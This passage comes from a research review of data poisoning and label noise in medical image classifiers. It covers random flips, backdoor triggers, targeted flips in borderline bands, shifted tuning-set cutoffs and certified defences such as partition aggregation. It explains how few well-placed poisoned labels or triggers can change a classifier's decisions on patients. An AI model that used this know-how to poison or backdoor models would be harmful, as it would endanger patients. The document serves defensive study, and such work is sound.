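| Neural network | 0.898 | 0.875 | 0.809 | 0.423 |
| Random forest | 0.912 | 0.906 | 0.812 | 0.420 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.904 | 0.902 | 0.863 | 0.203 |

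With 10% of the labels wrong, five of the six models lost at most 2.3 percentage points. The decision tree lost 8.9, probably because a single tree divides patients into very small groups, where a few wrong labels can outnumber the correct ones. The random forest, which averages many trees, barely changed. With 50% of the labels wrong, every model failed.

These figures probably make the models look more robust than they were. The support vector machine's accuracy was 0.885 with clean labels and 0.115 with half of them flipped, which add up to exactly 1. Most likely, about 88.5% of the test patients survived, and the model predicted survival for everyone when trained on clean labels and death for everyone when trained on the half-flipped ones. Label noise can do little damage to a model that never predicts death. Chang and colleagues report only accuracy for this experiment, so it is unclear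 how many deaths any of the models correctly predicted.

On the same records, a backdoor had a different effect from random label flipping. When Chang and colleagues added a trigger to some of the numerical measurements and poisoned 1% of the training data, the attack on logistic regression succeeded 94% of the time, with little effect on predictions for ordinary patients. Randomly flipping 1% of the labels left that model's accuracy at 0.885.

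### Random flips on slides

The 2025 study by Marini and colleagues included a similar test on whole-slide images. They changed 1% to 50% of the manual labels at random in three datasets and trained three designs of slide classifier on each. They measured the F1-score, which combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive calls that are right, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The results for a vision transformer, the best of the three designs with clean labels, were:

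| Task | Training slides | No changes | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celiac disease or normal | 1,499 | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.879 | 0.480 |
| Lung cancer, four classes | 2,550 | 0.763 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.643 |
| Colon, five possible findings | 6,555 | 0.831 | 0.833 | 0.829 | 0.807 |

For celiac disease, none of the three designs had a statistically significant drop in overall score when 10% of the labels were bad, but all three did at 20%. For lung and colon, the drop became significant only at 50%.

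About 300 wrong labels (20% of 1,499) harmed the celiac classifiers, while about 1,300 (20% of 6,555) did no measurable harm to the colon classifiers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fixed number of bad labels causes harm, but the same share also had different effects on the two sets of classifiers. Marini and colleagues suggest two reasons. The colon dataset was larger, so other slides could compensate for the mislabeled ones, and in a two-class problem a flipped label is always the opposite of the correct one.

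The second reason explains much of the difference at 50%. With two classes, labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. With four classes and evenly spread errors, the correct label is still the most common, at 50% compared with about 17% for each wrong one. The three datasets differ in both size and type of label, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A cleaner test would vary only the number of clean slides, keeping the disease and the number of flipped labels the same.

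Random label changes also do less harm than real mistakes, which cluster. Marini and colleagues' label-extraction program made most of its errors on long, wordy reports. In an earlier study, *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data by training computer-aided diagnosis models*, Marini, Marchesin and colleagues (2022) used the program to label 3,769 colon slides from two hospitals. At least one label was wrong on 25% of the slides from Catania in Italy (421 of 1,704) and on 15% of those from Radboud in the Netherlands (306 of 2,065). A classifier trained on these labels had an accuracy of 0.908 on separate test slides, compared with 0.912 for one trained on manual labels, a difference that was not statistically significant.

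The 15% to 25% figure counts a slide as mislabeled if any of its five yes-or-no labels was wrong. Label by label, the program was right 93.3% of the time for Catania and 95.0% for Radboud. The classifier therefore had to cope with 5% to 7% wrong labels rather than 15% to 25%, and random noise in that lower range did little harm in the later study.

The researchers also separately analyzed the slides that the program had mislabeled. On the Radboud slides, the F1-score was 0.571 with automatic labels and 0.627 with manual labels, a significant difference. On the Catania slides, the gap was smaller and not significant. The labeling errors reduced performance mostly on slides like those the program had mislabeled, which the overall accuracy did not show.

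### A rare tumor with eleven examples

The clearest evidence that the local share of bad labels matters comes from CanID (Putnam, Gout and colleagues, 2025), a classifier developed at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital. It identifies childhood cancers from the activity of thousands of genes in a tumor sample, rather than from slides. One version distinguishes 13 types of solid tumor and was trained on 456 samples. The other distinguishes 38 types of blood cancer and was trained on 1,313.

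The team shuffled the labels of 5% to 50% of the training samples, ten times at each level, and retrained the classifier each time. Accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value with up to 30% of labels shuffled for solid tumors and up to 20% for blood cancers. Above those levels, it dropped sharply. The blood cancers resemble one another more closely, so the classifier had a weaker signal to learn from even with correct labels. Both limits are far above the mislabeling rates of roughly 2% to 4% that Putnam and colleagues cite from earlier studies of gene-activity data.

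The researchers then examined rhabdoid tumor, a rare cancer with 11 training samples and 65 samples in an outside test set. Because they shuffled labels at random, the number of wrong labels among the 11 varied from almost none to several. As that number rose, CanID performed worse on rhabdoid tumors and left more of the test samples unclassified. The error rate across the whole dataset had no detectable additional effect. The classifier tolerated wrong labels on about 30% of the rhabdoid samples, or roughly three. Slightly more than that would be about 1% of the 456 training samples, but could be enough to damage the result for this cancer.

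Both sides of the argument can cite this result. The outcome depended on the proportion of bad labels within the rare class, but that proportion amounted to only a handful of files in the whole dataset. Adding thousands of samples of other cancers would probably not have prevented the damage.

### A tolerance that grows with the dataset

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a general rule for how much poisoning a task can withstand. Suppose a training set has N samples, and the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean samples to classify a given case accurately. Its conjecture is that no defense can guarantee accuracy on that case against more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned samples.

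If a case takes n = 500 clean slides to learn, the limit is on the order of 20 poisoned slides in a dataset of 10,000 and 2,000 in a dataset of a million. The tolerable share is about 1/n, or 0.2%, regardless of the dataset's size. Harder cases take more clean slides to learn, so their tolerable share is lower.

An example shows where the rule comes from. Suppose 1% of slides show a rare pattern, and a learner must learn whether it is malignant or benign. The learner needs about 100 slides to get one example of the pattern, so n is about 100. In a dataset of 10,000 slides, about 100 show the pattern. If an attacker relabels those 100, a dataset in which the pattern is malignant looks exactly like one in which it is benign, and no learning method can tell the difference. The attacker has changed 100 slides, which is N/n.

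Wang and colleagues prove a general version of each half of this argument. They write δ for the total variation distance between two possible worlds, which is the most that any event's probability can differ between them. A learner needs a number of samples at least proportional to 1/δ to tell the worlds apart, and an attacker can make one look like the other by changing δ × N samples on average. In the example, δ is 0.01.

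The full rule remains a conjecture. The researchers prove it only for simplified problems, such as pure memorization and classes that form round clouds of points. They assume an attacker who knows how clean data are distributed and can both add and remove samples. A hospital employee who can only change some labels has less power and might need to corrupt more samples.

The rule also limits what the best defense could achieve, but ordinary training may not come close to that limit. Souly and colleagues planted their 250 documents in the training data of models that had no such defense, so the nearly constant number of documents they needed does not contradict the rule.

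Wang and colleagues cite a proof that falls between the two camps. According to the proof, if an attacker would succeed fairly often by doing nothing, replacing a number of samples roughly proportional to the square root of the dataset's size is enough. When a dataset grows from 10,000 slides to a million, that number grows tenfold, but its share of the dataset falls to a tenth of what it was. The proof's condition fits cases that a classifier already gets wrong some of the time. For these, a larger dataset would help, but less than a pure share rule implies.

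### A guarantee that takes the form of a count

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) presents a working defense based on the idea that correct data can outvote poisoned data. The method splits the training set into k separate parts, assigning each sample by a fixed rule that depends only on that sample. It trains one classifier on each part, and the k classifiers vote on every new case. A sample that an attacker adds or removes changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

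Suppose 101 classifiers vote on a slide, 70 for cancer and 31 for benign. Changing 19 votes leaves cancer ahead by 51 to 50, and changing 20 reverses the result. The method can therefore certify that no addition or removal of up to 19 training samples, however cleverly chosen, would change this slide's result. In general, with the votes for the winning class and the runner-up, the certified number is

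(winning votes − runner-up votes) / 2, rounded down

with a small adjustment for ties. The proof assumes that training is deterministic, meaning that the same data always produce the same classifier. It guarantees that the answer will not change, which is useful only if the answer was right.

For attackers who can change labels but not images, Levine and Feizi offer a stronger version. Each classifier learns from all the images but sees only the labels in its own part. They tested both versions on standard image collections and report how many changes they could certify for at least half of the test images:

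| Image collection | Samples added or removed | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | over 500 | over 600 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 9 | over 300 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |

The certificate is a count, but its size depends on how much data the task needs. Each part must contain enough samples, about n, to train a reasonably accurate classifier, so a dataset of N samples yields about N/n parts and a certificate of at most half that number. Digits can be learned from far fewer samples than photographs, which is why two collections of similar size have such different certificates. For the same task, ten times as much data would allow ten times as many parts, and the certified share would stay about the same.

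The number of parts matches the limit in the lethal dose conjecture up to a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, no defense can do much better than this one, except by learning from fewer samples. Wang and colleagues tried this by training on altered copies of the images, a common way to learn more from the same data. This doubled the certified number of changes for the photographs and tripled it for the traffic signs, without reducing accuracy.

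The guarantee also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that an attacker has to poison training samples to create a backdoor, and each poisoned sample still reaches only one part. The guarantee assumes that the trigger would not fool a classifier trained on clean data.

Marini and colleagues cite earlier work that reached almost perfect cancer detection in whole-slide images with around 10,000 slides per dataset. If a classifier needed that many, the 33,543 training slides of Paige Prostate would make only three parts, and even a unanimous vote would guarantee the prediction against only one added or removed slide. If 1,000 slides were enough, there would be 33 parts, and the certificate would cover at most 16 such changes. A good pretrained encoder should reduce the number of labeled slides a classifier needs, provided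 that nobody has tampered with the encoder. The classifier might withstand far more poisoning than the certificate covers, since the certificate is only a guaranteed minimum.

### Attackers can choose their samples

The random-flip experiments are seriously limited as evidence about attacks because an attacker can choose which samples to mislabel, and a small share of carefully chosen ones can do a lot of damage.

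Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, demonstrated this with warfarin, a blood thinner that causes bleeding if the dose is too high and allows clots if it is too low. They used a public dataset from 59 contributors, each of whom supplied 1.7% of the records on average. They added 2% harmful records, about one contributor's share, and trained seven kinds of models to predict the right dose.

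The models' median mean absolute error (the average distance between the predicted and the correct dose) rose from 8.49 to 11.07. About a fifth fewer patients had a predicted dose within 20% of the correct one. Müller and colleagues also ran the attack on 26 datasets, where adding 4% poisoned data doubled the mean squared error of most models.

The size of this effect does not carry over directly to pathology. Dose prediction is a regression problem, in which the model predicts a quantity. Many regression methods minimize squared error, so a record with an extreme value can shift the model a lot. In the toy slide classifier, the gap between a score and a label cannot exceed 1, which limits the influence of any single flipped label.

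The warfarin study itself shows how much that limit matters. The error of Huber regression, which caps the influence of records that fit badly, rose only from 8.40 to 8.46 on the same poisoned data. A defense that repeatedly discards the worst-fitting records brought the median error back to 8.51. Both remedies worked because the harmful records fit badly. A wrong label on a borderline slide fits almost as well as the right one, so these remedies would be less likely to catch flipped labels concentrated on such slides.

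Even so, the study does not show that the share stops mattering when an attacker chooses the samples. Across the 26 datasets, the error of most models rose roughly in proportion to the poisoned share. Müller and colleagues did not add clean records while holding the number of poisoned ones fixed, so they did not test the two claims against each other. In the toy group of similar slides, an attacker who chooses carefully can succeed with a much smaller share of the whole dataset, but each correctly labeled slide of the same kind added to the dataset still raises the number of flips required.

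## How mislabeled slides move a decision threshold

The similar slides in the toy group were all cancers. Among borderline slides, some are cancer and some are benign, and the stained tissue alone isn't enough to tell which. Extra stains or a second biopsy might show that 60% of the slides with a certain appearance are cancer. A good classifier gives these slides a score of about 0.60, so a fairly small number of wrong labels can push their score below a threshold of 0.50.

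### Flips inside a borderline band

A borderline band is a group of slides whose true probability of disease is near the operating threshold. Suppose a band has n slides, a share p of them show cancer, and they look so alike that the classifier gives them all the same score. As in the all-cancer group, the score settles at the share of slides labeled "cancer", which is p if the labels are right.

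If someone changes m of the cancer labels to "benign", only p × n − m slides keep the label "cancer". A well-fitted classifier then learns

score = (p × n − m) / n = p − m/n

This is a special case of a result that Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, proved for label errors whose frequency varies from one kind of case to another. If a slide's true probability of disease is η, a diseased slide like it loses its label with probability ρ₁, and a healthy one gains a wrong label with probability ρ₀, then the probability that the slide is labeled "disease" is

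(1 − ρ₁) × η + ρ₀ × (1 − η)

In the band, ρ₀ is 0 and ρ₁ is m divided by the number of cancers, p × n. Substituting these gives p − m/n again.

Suppose a classifier is trained on 10,000 slides and calls a slide cancer when its score is above 0.50. The training set includes 200 similar borderline slides, 120 cancer and 80 benign, so the classifier scores them 0.60 and calls them all cancer. Relabeling 40 of the 120 cancers as benign leaves 80 of the 200 slides labeled cancer, and the score falls to 0.40. The retrained classifier calls all 200 benign, along with any new patient's cancer that looks like them, although only 0.4% of the labels in the training set have changed.

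Flips scattered at random lower the band's score much less. If 300 flips fall at random on the 3,000 cancers, about 12 land in the band. The score drops to 108/200, or 0.54, and the band stays positive even though the dataset has more than seven times as many wrong labels. Lowering the score to 0.50 takes 20 flips inside the band but 500 random flips, 25 times as many, because only one in 25 cancers is in the band.

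For any threshold t, the number of flips that brings a band down to the threshold is

m = n × (p − t)

A group of 200 slides that is 98% cancer would need 96 flipped labels to reach 0.50, nearly five times as many as the borderline band. The borderline band needs fewer because its correct labels are already more evenly split between cancer and non-cancer.

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, found a similar pattern in experiments with linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. They looked for the smallest number of added samples that would make a classifier mislabel at least half of a chosen subgroup. Nearly all subgroups were easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily, but some were much harder to attack than others when the classes were well separated.

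Subgroups tended to be harder to poison when a model that got them wrong fit the clean data much worse than one that got them right. In the band, for example, calling every slide positive produces 80 errors on the correct labels, and calling every slide benign produces 120. Each label flipped from positive to benign adds one error to the first count and removes one from the second. This narrows the gap of 40 by two, so after 20 flips both answers fit equally well.

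### Why honest errors in the same band may do less

The direction of labeling errors matters as much as their location. Suppose a third of the labels in the band are wrong, among both cancers and benign slides. About 40 cancers are then labeled "benign" and about 27 benign slides are labeled "cancer". The score is 107/200, or 0.53, so the band stays positive. These 67 errors do less harm than 40 errors in the same direction.

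Uniform random labeling errors don't change the best classifier at a threshold of 0.50. Menon and colleagues prove that this also holds when the error rate is much higher for difficult slides than for easy ones, as it probably is in pathology, provided that the rate is always below 50% and is the same for cancers and benign slides that look alike.

The result depends on the threshold being 0.50. At any other threshold t, with a balanced error rate f, a slide's true probability exceeds t exactly when its noisy probability exceeds

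t + f × (1 − 2t)

Suppose a cancer-screening tool uses a threshold of 0.20 so that it misses few cancers, and 10% of its training labels are wrong at random. The developer would have to raise the threshold to 0.26 to get the same results as with correct labels. If it stays at 0.20, a slide with a true probability of 0.15 gets a score of 0.22 and becomes a false alarm. Developers who want high sensitivity often need a threshold well below 0.50, so even errors that affect both classes equally can shift their results.

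The threshold also determines which slides are borderline. At the threshold of 0.41 from the earlier tuning example, moving the band of slides that scores 0.60 would take 38 label flips, but moving a band of the same size that scores 0.45 would take only 8.

### When the count decides and when the share does

The size of the whole dataset affects the number of flips needed, n × (p − t), only if it changes n, the number of similar slides.

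Suppose the developers collect ten times as many slides with the same mix of tissue. The dataset now has 100,000 slides and the band has 2,000, of which 1,200 are cancer. Forty flips leave 1,160 cancer labels and a score of 0.58, so every slide in the band is still classified as positive. The attacker would need 200 flips to reach 0.50, ten times as many as before.

But the extra 90,000 slides might include none like those in the band. If the band consists of a rare subtype that only one hospital sees, and the new slides come from elsewhere, the band still has 200 slides. Forty flipped labels still lower its score to 0.40, although they now make up only 0.04% of the dataset.

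| Where the flips are | Slides in dataset | Slides in band | Share of all labels flipped | Band's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in the band | 10,000 | 200 | 0.4% | 0.40 |
| 300 spread over all cancers | 10,000 | 200 | 3% | 0.54 |
| 40 in the band, which grew with the dataset | 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.04% | 0.58 |
| 40 in the band, which did not grow | 100,000 | 200 | 0.04% | 0.40 |

The last two rows have the same number of flips and the same share of bad labels in the dataset, but opposite results. Predicting the outcome also requires knowing how many correctly labeled slides resemble the flipped ones. In practice, a band will often grow more slowly than the dataset. If the band triples to 600 slides while the dataset grows tenfold, the attacker needs 60 flips instead of 20, but they make up a smaller share of the data.

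In a backdoor attack, every slide that carries the trigger is mislabeled, so m equals n, and a group of cancers (p = 1) ends up with a score of 0 for any value of m. The formula describes where the score settles after enough training, not how quickly it gets there. It therefore implies that one poisoned slide is enough, even though one slide moves the weights only slightly.

The 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues are therefore best understood as the number needed for a model to learn the trigger. Flipping labels in a borderline band takes additional mislabeled slides, because the wrong labels must also outweigh the correct ones on similar slides. The number of samples needed for learning stays about the same as the dataset grows, while the number needed to outweigh correct labels grows with the number of similar slides. The two sides of the debate have mostly measured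 different quantities.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a classifier that makes a separate decision for each of k kinds of sample in a dataset of size N, adding at most N/k samples is enough to change the classifier more often than not. This bound is the average number of samples per kind, so it grows with the dataset only if that average grows. With 10,000 slides of 50 kinds, the bound is 200 samples. It rises to 2,000 if the dataset grows to 100,000 slides of the same 50 kinds, but stays at 200 if the new slides include new kinds of tissue that bring the total to 500 kinds.

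The bound has the same form as the lethal dose conjecture, since a learner needs about k samples to see k kinds even once. Wang and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Gao and colleagues suggesting that a defense is possible whenever the number of poisoned samples grows more slowly than the dataset. This fits the case where the band grows with the dataset, because a fixed number of flips eventually becomes too small a share of the band to move the threshold. It does not help with the rare subtype, because adding data of other kinds does not make that subtype easier to learn.

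Flipping labels in one band also has little effect on another. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) makes a related objection to applying the lethal dose conjecture, which concerns one test case at a time, to attacks on all cases at once. It argues that the conjecture can overestimate such attacks because different cases may require different poisoned samples. In the example, an attacker who wanted to move ten separate bands would need separate flips for each.

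The overall share of poisoned images can be a poor predictor of an attack's success. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) kept 1% of the training images poisoned while varying the size of the training set, so the number of poisoned images changed with it. The success rate should have stayed flat if only the share mattered, or risen with the size of the set if only the number did. Instead, there was no consistent trend across four kinds of attack. These attacks used specially altered images rather than flipped labels, so the band formula does not apply to them, but the result is a good reason not to compare experiments by poisoning rate alone.

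### A changed cutoff

Wrong labels in the tuning set move the cutoff without changing the scores. Even without an attack, a classifier can have informative scores and a bad cutoff. In *Pretraining Multiple Instance Learning Networks with Multi-Teacher Distillation* (2026), a simple classifier used the output of an existing pathology encoder to predict whether breast cancers had estrogen receptors. Its AUC was 80.8%, which means that a randomly chosen positive slide outscored a randomly chosen negative one about 81% of the time. Yet its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 50.0%, the same as if it had given every slide the same answer. A better cutoff would have raised the balanced accuracy without changing the scores.

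Suppose a tuning set contains 200 cancers and the developers want a sensitivity of at least 98%. With correct labels, they set the cutoff just below the 196th-highest cancer score, since 196 of 200 is 98%.

If the four lowest-scoring cancers are labeled "benign", the developers see only 196 cancers. They need to catch 98% of those, or 192.08, so they put the cutoff just under the 193rd-highest score and report a sensitivity of 193/196, or 98.5%. The true sensitivity is 193/200, or 96.5%. The classifier misses seven cancers instead of four, and the developers count four of the seven as correctly classified benign slides, so the reported specificity also rises slightly.

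If the 196th cancer scored 0.31 and the 193rd scored 0.36, the cutoff has risen by 0.05. Every future slide that scores between those values is now classified as negative instead of positive, whatever kind of tissue it shows. Flipped labels in the training set, by contrast, mainly affect slides that resemble the flipped ones. The shifted cutoff is also easier to repair, because the tuning labels can be corrected and the cutoff chosen again without retraining the classifier.

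Apart from rounding, the true sensitivity after such flips is

true sensitivity = target × (1 − flipped cancers / all cancers in the tuning set)

The share decides here too, but it is the share of cancers in the tuning set. With 2,000 cancers in the tuning set, four flips lower the true sensitivity only from 98.0% to 97.85%. Getting it down to 96.5% takes 31 flips, and 40 lower it to 96.05%. (Ten times as many cancers would need exactly ten times as many flips if developers could count fractions of a slide.)

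A tuning set is usually much smaller than the training set, so the same share of it is far fewer slides. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) notes that pretrained encoders reduce the number of labels developers need. Each label may therefore have even more influence on the result.

Which cancers are mislabeled matters even more than how many. If the four mislabeled cancers were chosen at random, the other 196 would have about the same spread of scores as before, and the true sensitivity would stay near 98%. But honest mistakes are rarely random. The cancers that a classifier scores lowest are probably often the small or unusual ones that pathologists also miss, so ordinary errors may raise the cutoff in the same way as planted ones.

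Benign slides mislabeled as cancer can lower the cutoff. Suppose five such slides score below all 200 real cancers. To reach 98% of the 205 slides labeled "cancer", the classifier must flag 201, so the developers have to set the cutoff just below the highest-scoring of the five. If that slide scores 0.02, the classifier will flag almost every slide. With four mislabeled slides, the classifier needs to flag only 200, and the cutoff stays just below the lowest-scoring real cancer. With a 98% target, about 2% of the cancer labels can be wrong in this way before the cutoff falls among benign slides.

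The effect of changed scores can also depend on whether the developers choose the cutoff again. In the training example, the band held 120 of the 3,000 cancers, or 4%, and flipping 40 labels lowered its score from 0.60 to 0.40. If the cutoff stays locked at 0.50, the classifier misses that 4%. If the developers choose the cutoff again with correct tuning labels and a 98% target, they cannot miss 4% of cancers and still meet the target, so they have to put the cutoff below 0.40. The classifier then finds those cancers but also flags every benign slide that scores between the new cutoff and 0.50, so the attack produces false alarms instead of missed cancers.

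### How real classifiers depart from the formula

The formula assumes that the classifier can change the band's score without affecting other slides, which a model with a smooth boundary cannot always do. Suppose the model cannot tell the 200 slides in the band from another 300 slides, 60% of which are also cancer. The 40 flips then spread over 500 slides, and all of them score 0.60 − 40/500, or 0.52. The band stays positive, but the score also falls for 300 slides whose labels were not changed. In effect, n is the number of slides that the model treats alike, and that group may not match any category a pathologist would recognize.

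Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) show this in *Fragile Giants* with artificial data in which each sample is a point on a plane. They flipped two-thirds of the labels in one cluster. The boundary of a logistic regression, a simple classifier, hardly moved because correctly labeled points in nearby clusters held it in place. A neural network with two layers and 300 nodes instead bent its boundary around the poisoned cluster.

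The same difference appeared in most of their 1,626 experiments on real data. When they flipped half the labels in a subgroup of records about people, the largest models lost 82% more accuracy on that subgroup than the smallest models did. For online comments, the largest models lost 27% more. For photographs of faces, there was no difference with half the labels flipped, but the largest models lost 22% more with two-thirds flipped.

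Many pathology developers freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier on its output. A single-layer classifier trained this way is a logistic regression on that output. The attention-based classifier described earlier is close to this, but it also learns the tile weights.

Jagielski and colleagues compared the two ways of training on a network that predicts gender from photographs of faces. They trained either the last layer alone, which has about 8,000 parameters, or all 134 million parameters. They then doubled the number of images in a subgroup by adding mislabeled ones. In the five worst-affected subgroups, accuracy fell by an average of 13.2 percentage points with last-layer training and 38.5 points with full training. Accuracy on everyone else fell by 0.3 and 2.9 points, respectively.

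A frozen encoder therefore seems to give some protection against plain label flips. The comparison is imperfect because the five worst subgroups may have differed between the two versions, and the fully trained network was already more accurate (96.3% compared with 84.6%). The protection also depends on what the encoder has learned. In another experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, attacks did more damage to groups of images with similar last-layer representations than to groups with similar raw pixels (32.7 points compared with 18.7). If a pathology encoder separates a rare tumor clearly from everything else, even a simple classifier can learn a wrong label for that tumor, because neighboring samples do little to counteract it.

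**Regularization.** Developers often add a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimizes, as Rose and colleagues did for their linear classifiers. The usual penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where the developer chooses λ. The penalty should dampen the effect of flipped labels, because moving one band away from its neighbors requires larger weights, which the penalty discourages.

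To see by how much, suppose the features that the band shares with other slides give it a score of 0.60, and the classifier can change that score only through one extra weight, v:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.405 + v))

If q is the share of the band labeled "cancer" and training minimizes the total error plus the penalty, v settles where

n × (score − q) + λ × v = 0

With no penalty, the score equals q, as in the band formula. With λ = 100, a band of 200 slides and 40 flips, q is 0.40 but the score falls only to 0.53, so the band stays positive. In a band of 2,000 slides with 400 flips, q is also 0.40, but the score falls to 0.43. The same penalty protects the small band and not the large one, because 2,000 slides push ten times as hard against it. (It would also make the classifier slower to learn a small group's correct labels if they differed from those of its neighbors, so a large penalty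 is not a free defense.)

A large network can memorize every training label, right or wrong. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes this overfitting as a reason label flips work, since a deep network has no built-in way to tell a wrong label from a correct one. The risk to patients depends on whether the network makes the error only on the flipped slides or also on new ones.

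*Distributional Generalization* (2020) describes an experiment in which a network learned to tell animals from objects in small photographs. In the training set, 30% of the cats were labeled "object". According to the band formula, a well-fitted model should give cats a score of 0.70 for "animal" and classify all of them correctly. But a network that fitted its training labels perfectly classified about 30% of new cats as objects. It classified other animals almost as well as before, even though the training labels didn't identify which animals were cats.

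If a pathology classifier behaved like that network, the attack would switch only some of the band from positive to negative. About 60% of new slides in the band would be positive before the attack and about 40% after it. Even a few flips would change some results. In the dataset of 100,000 slides, 40 flips lower the score from 0.60 to 0.58. That changes no results with a well-fitted classifier, but this one would turn about 2% of new slides in the band from positive to negative.

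The image experiments by Jagielski and colleagues look more like this gradual response than like a switch. They added wrongly labeled images to subgroups of a collection with ten classes and measured how far accuracy on each subgroup fell. The averages for the five worst-affected subgroups were:

| Wrong labels added per original image | Wrong share of the subgroup's labels | Drop in accuracy, small network | Drop in accuracy, large network |
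|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 16.3 points | 29.4 points |
| 1 | 50% | 32.7 points | 61.6 points |
| 2 | 67% | 48.0 points | 62.7 points |

The shares of wrong labels are accurate only if the original labels in each subgroup were correct and all the same. If they were, a switch at 50% would have produced no loss in the first row and a complete loss in the last, but neither happened. These were the worst of 100 subgroups, so a typical one would have lost less.

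Memorization can also keep wrong labels from affecting new cases. When Gupta and colleagues flipped labels in the smallest subgroups of their comment and face datasets, accuracy on new members of those subgroups fell by only 4 and 9 percentage points on average, even at high poisoning rates. They conclude that the models did not extend the wrong labels to the rest of the subgroup. The effect varied by model for a somewhat larger group, non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists. When two-thirds of the group's 314 labels were flipped, accuracy fell by 2 percentage points for the smallest language model and by 82 for a larger one.

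This seems to conflict with the result for rhabdoid tumors in the study by Putnam and colleagues, where a few wrong labels among 11 samples did damage. The results probably differ because rhabdoid tumor was its own class, with a distinctive pattern of gene activity. The small subgroups in the face collection were defined by features such as hair color and age, which had little to do with the task and which the model had to infer from the pixels. A rare tumor subtype on a slide could resemble either case. If the encoder represents the subtype as distinct from common tumors, a few flipped labels may be enough to do damage, but if it places the subtype among common tumors, their correct labels will help protect it.

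## What experiments on medical image models show

Only experiments on pathology images can show which of these cases a rare tumor resembles, and few poisoning studies have used such images. The idea that a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough also needs testing on pathology images, because its best evidence comes from language models.

### Where the figure of 200 to 400 images comes from

Abtahi and colleagues make the most specific claim about images. They estimate that poisoning a convolutional network takes 200 to 400 images, whatever the size of its training set. Supporting this claim would require training the same kind of network on 10,000 images and on a million, and finding how many poisoned images the attack needs in each case. Abtahi and colleagues describe no such experiment. They cite one paper, *BadNets* (2019) by Gu and colleagues, whose attack uses a visible patch as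 the trigger. That citation does not establish that the size of the training set is irrelevant, because a patch can work well as a trigger even if larger datasets require more poisoned images.

Their own evidence table adds to the doubt. For convolutional networks, they again cite *BadNets* but put the number at 100 to 500. The range of 200 to 400 is in the row for vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. They source that row to a 2018 paper, published about two years before researchers introduced the vision transformer.

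The support from medicine is even weaker. Abtahi and colleagues cite two papers for the statement that researchers have poisoned medical imaging models with small numbers of samples. One is *BadNets* again, and the other studies whether AI can recognize a patient's race from medical images, not data poisoning.

The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues has been cited as evidence that 250 poisoned samples are enough, but no series of runs in it held the number of poisoned images fixed while the dataset grew. The estimate of 200 to 400 may be about right for some triggers, but it has not yet been confirmed.

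### Adding clean photographs

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested four clean-label poisoning attacks in detail on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

Two of the attacks use no trigger and target a single image. In feature collision, the attacker alters pictures of frogs, for example, until an encoder gives them nearly the same list of numbers as one picture of an airplane. The altered pictures are still labeled "frog", so the classifier learns to label anything with those numbers a frog, including the airplane. The convex polytope attack surrounds the airplane's numbers with those of several altered pictures. The other two attacks, the clean-label backdoor and the hidden-trigger backdoor, make the classifier misread images that carry a small patch.

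In the series with 1% of the images poisoned, the attacks' success rates changed in different ways as the dataset grew:

| Attack | 5 of 500 | 25 of 2,500 | 100 of 10,000 | 200 of 20,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision (no trigger) | 46% | 67% | 72% | 76% | 78% |
| Convex polytope (no trigger) | 100% | 98% | 82% | 76% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 92% |
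| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 43% | 55% | 56% | 53% |

The results for the clean-label backdoor largely match the fixed-count claim. The attack hardly worked with 200 poisoned images, then succeeded 30% of the time with 300, 68% with 400 and 92% with 500, although poisoned images made up the same share of the data each time. But the clean data grew along with the poisoned images, so these runs cannot show how well 500 poisoned images would have worked in a smaller or larger dataset. The convex polytope attack, by contrast, got weaker as the numbers of poisoned and clean images rose.

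Schwarzschild and colleagues first ran each attack in a different setup, following the paper that introduced it. They then repeated the 1% series using one setup for all four attacks. In this shared setup, an encoder trained on other photographs stayed frozen and only a final layer learned from the poisoned data, much as in many pathology classifiers. They also used this setup to increase the number of poisoned images while keeping the dataset at 2,500 images.

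Comparing the two series gives something close to the missing experiment. The larger dataset sizes below follow from the 1% rate:

| Poisoned images | Larger dataset | Feature collision: 2,500 images | Feature collision: larger dataset | Convex polytope: 2,500 images | Convex polytope: larger dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 23% | 10% | 24% | 19% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 59% | 23% | 38% | 19% |
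| 250 | 25,000 | 93% | 14% | 49% | 2% |

Within each row, the number of poisoned images is the same, and the classifier saw each one equally often because training made 40 passes through the data. Only the amount of clean data differs, and both attacks succeeded less often when there was more of it. Each rate comes from about 100 trials and has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, so chance could explain the gap for the convex polytope attack with 50 images but not the large gaps in the last row.

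Dilution therefore worked against attacks without a trigger, probably because, as with label flips, a larger dataset contains more correctly labeled airplanes that resemble the target.

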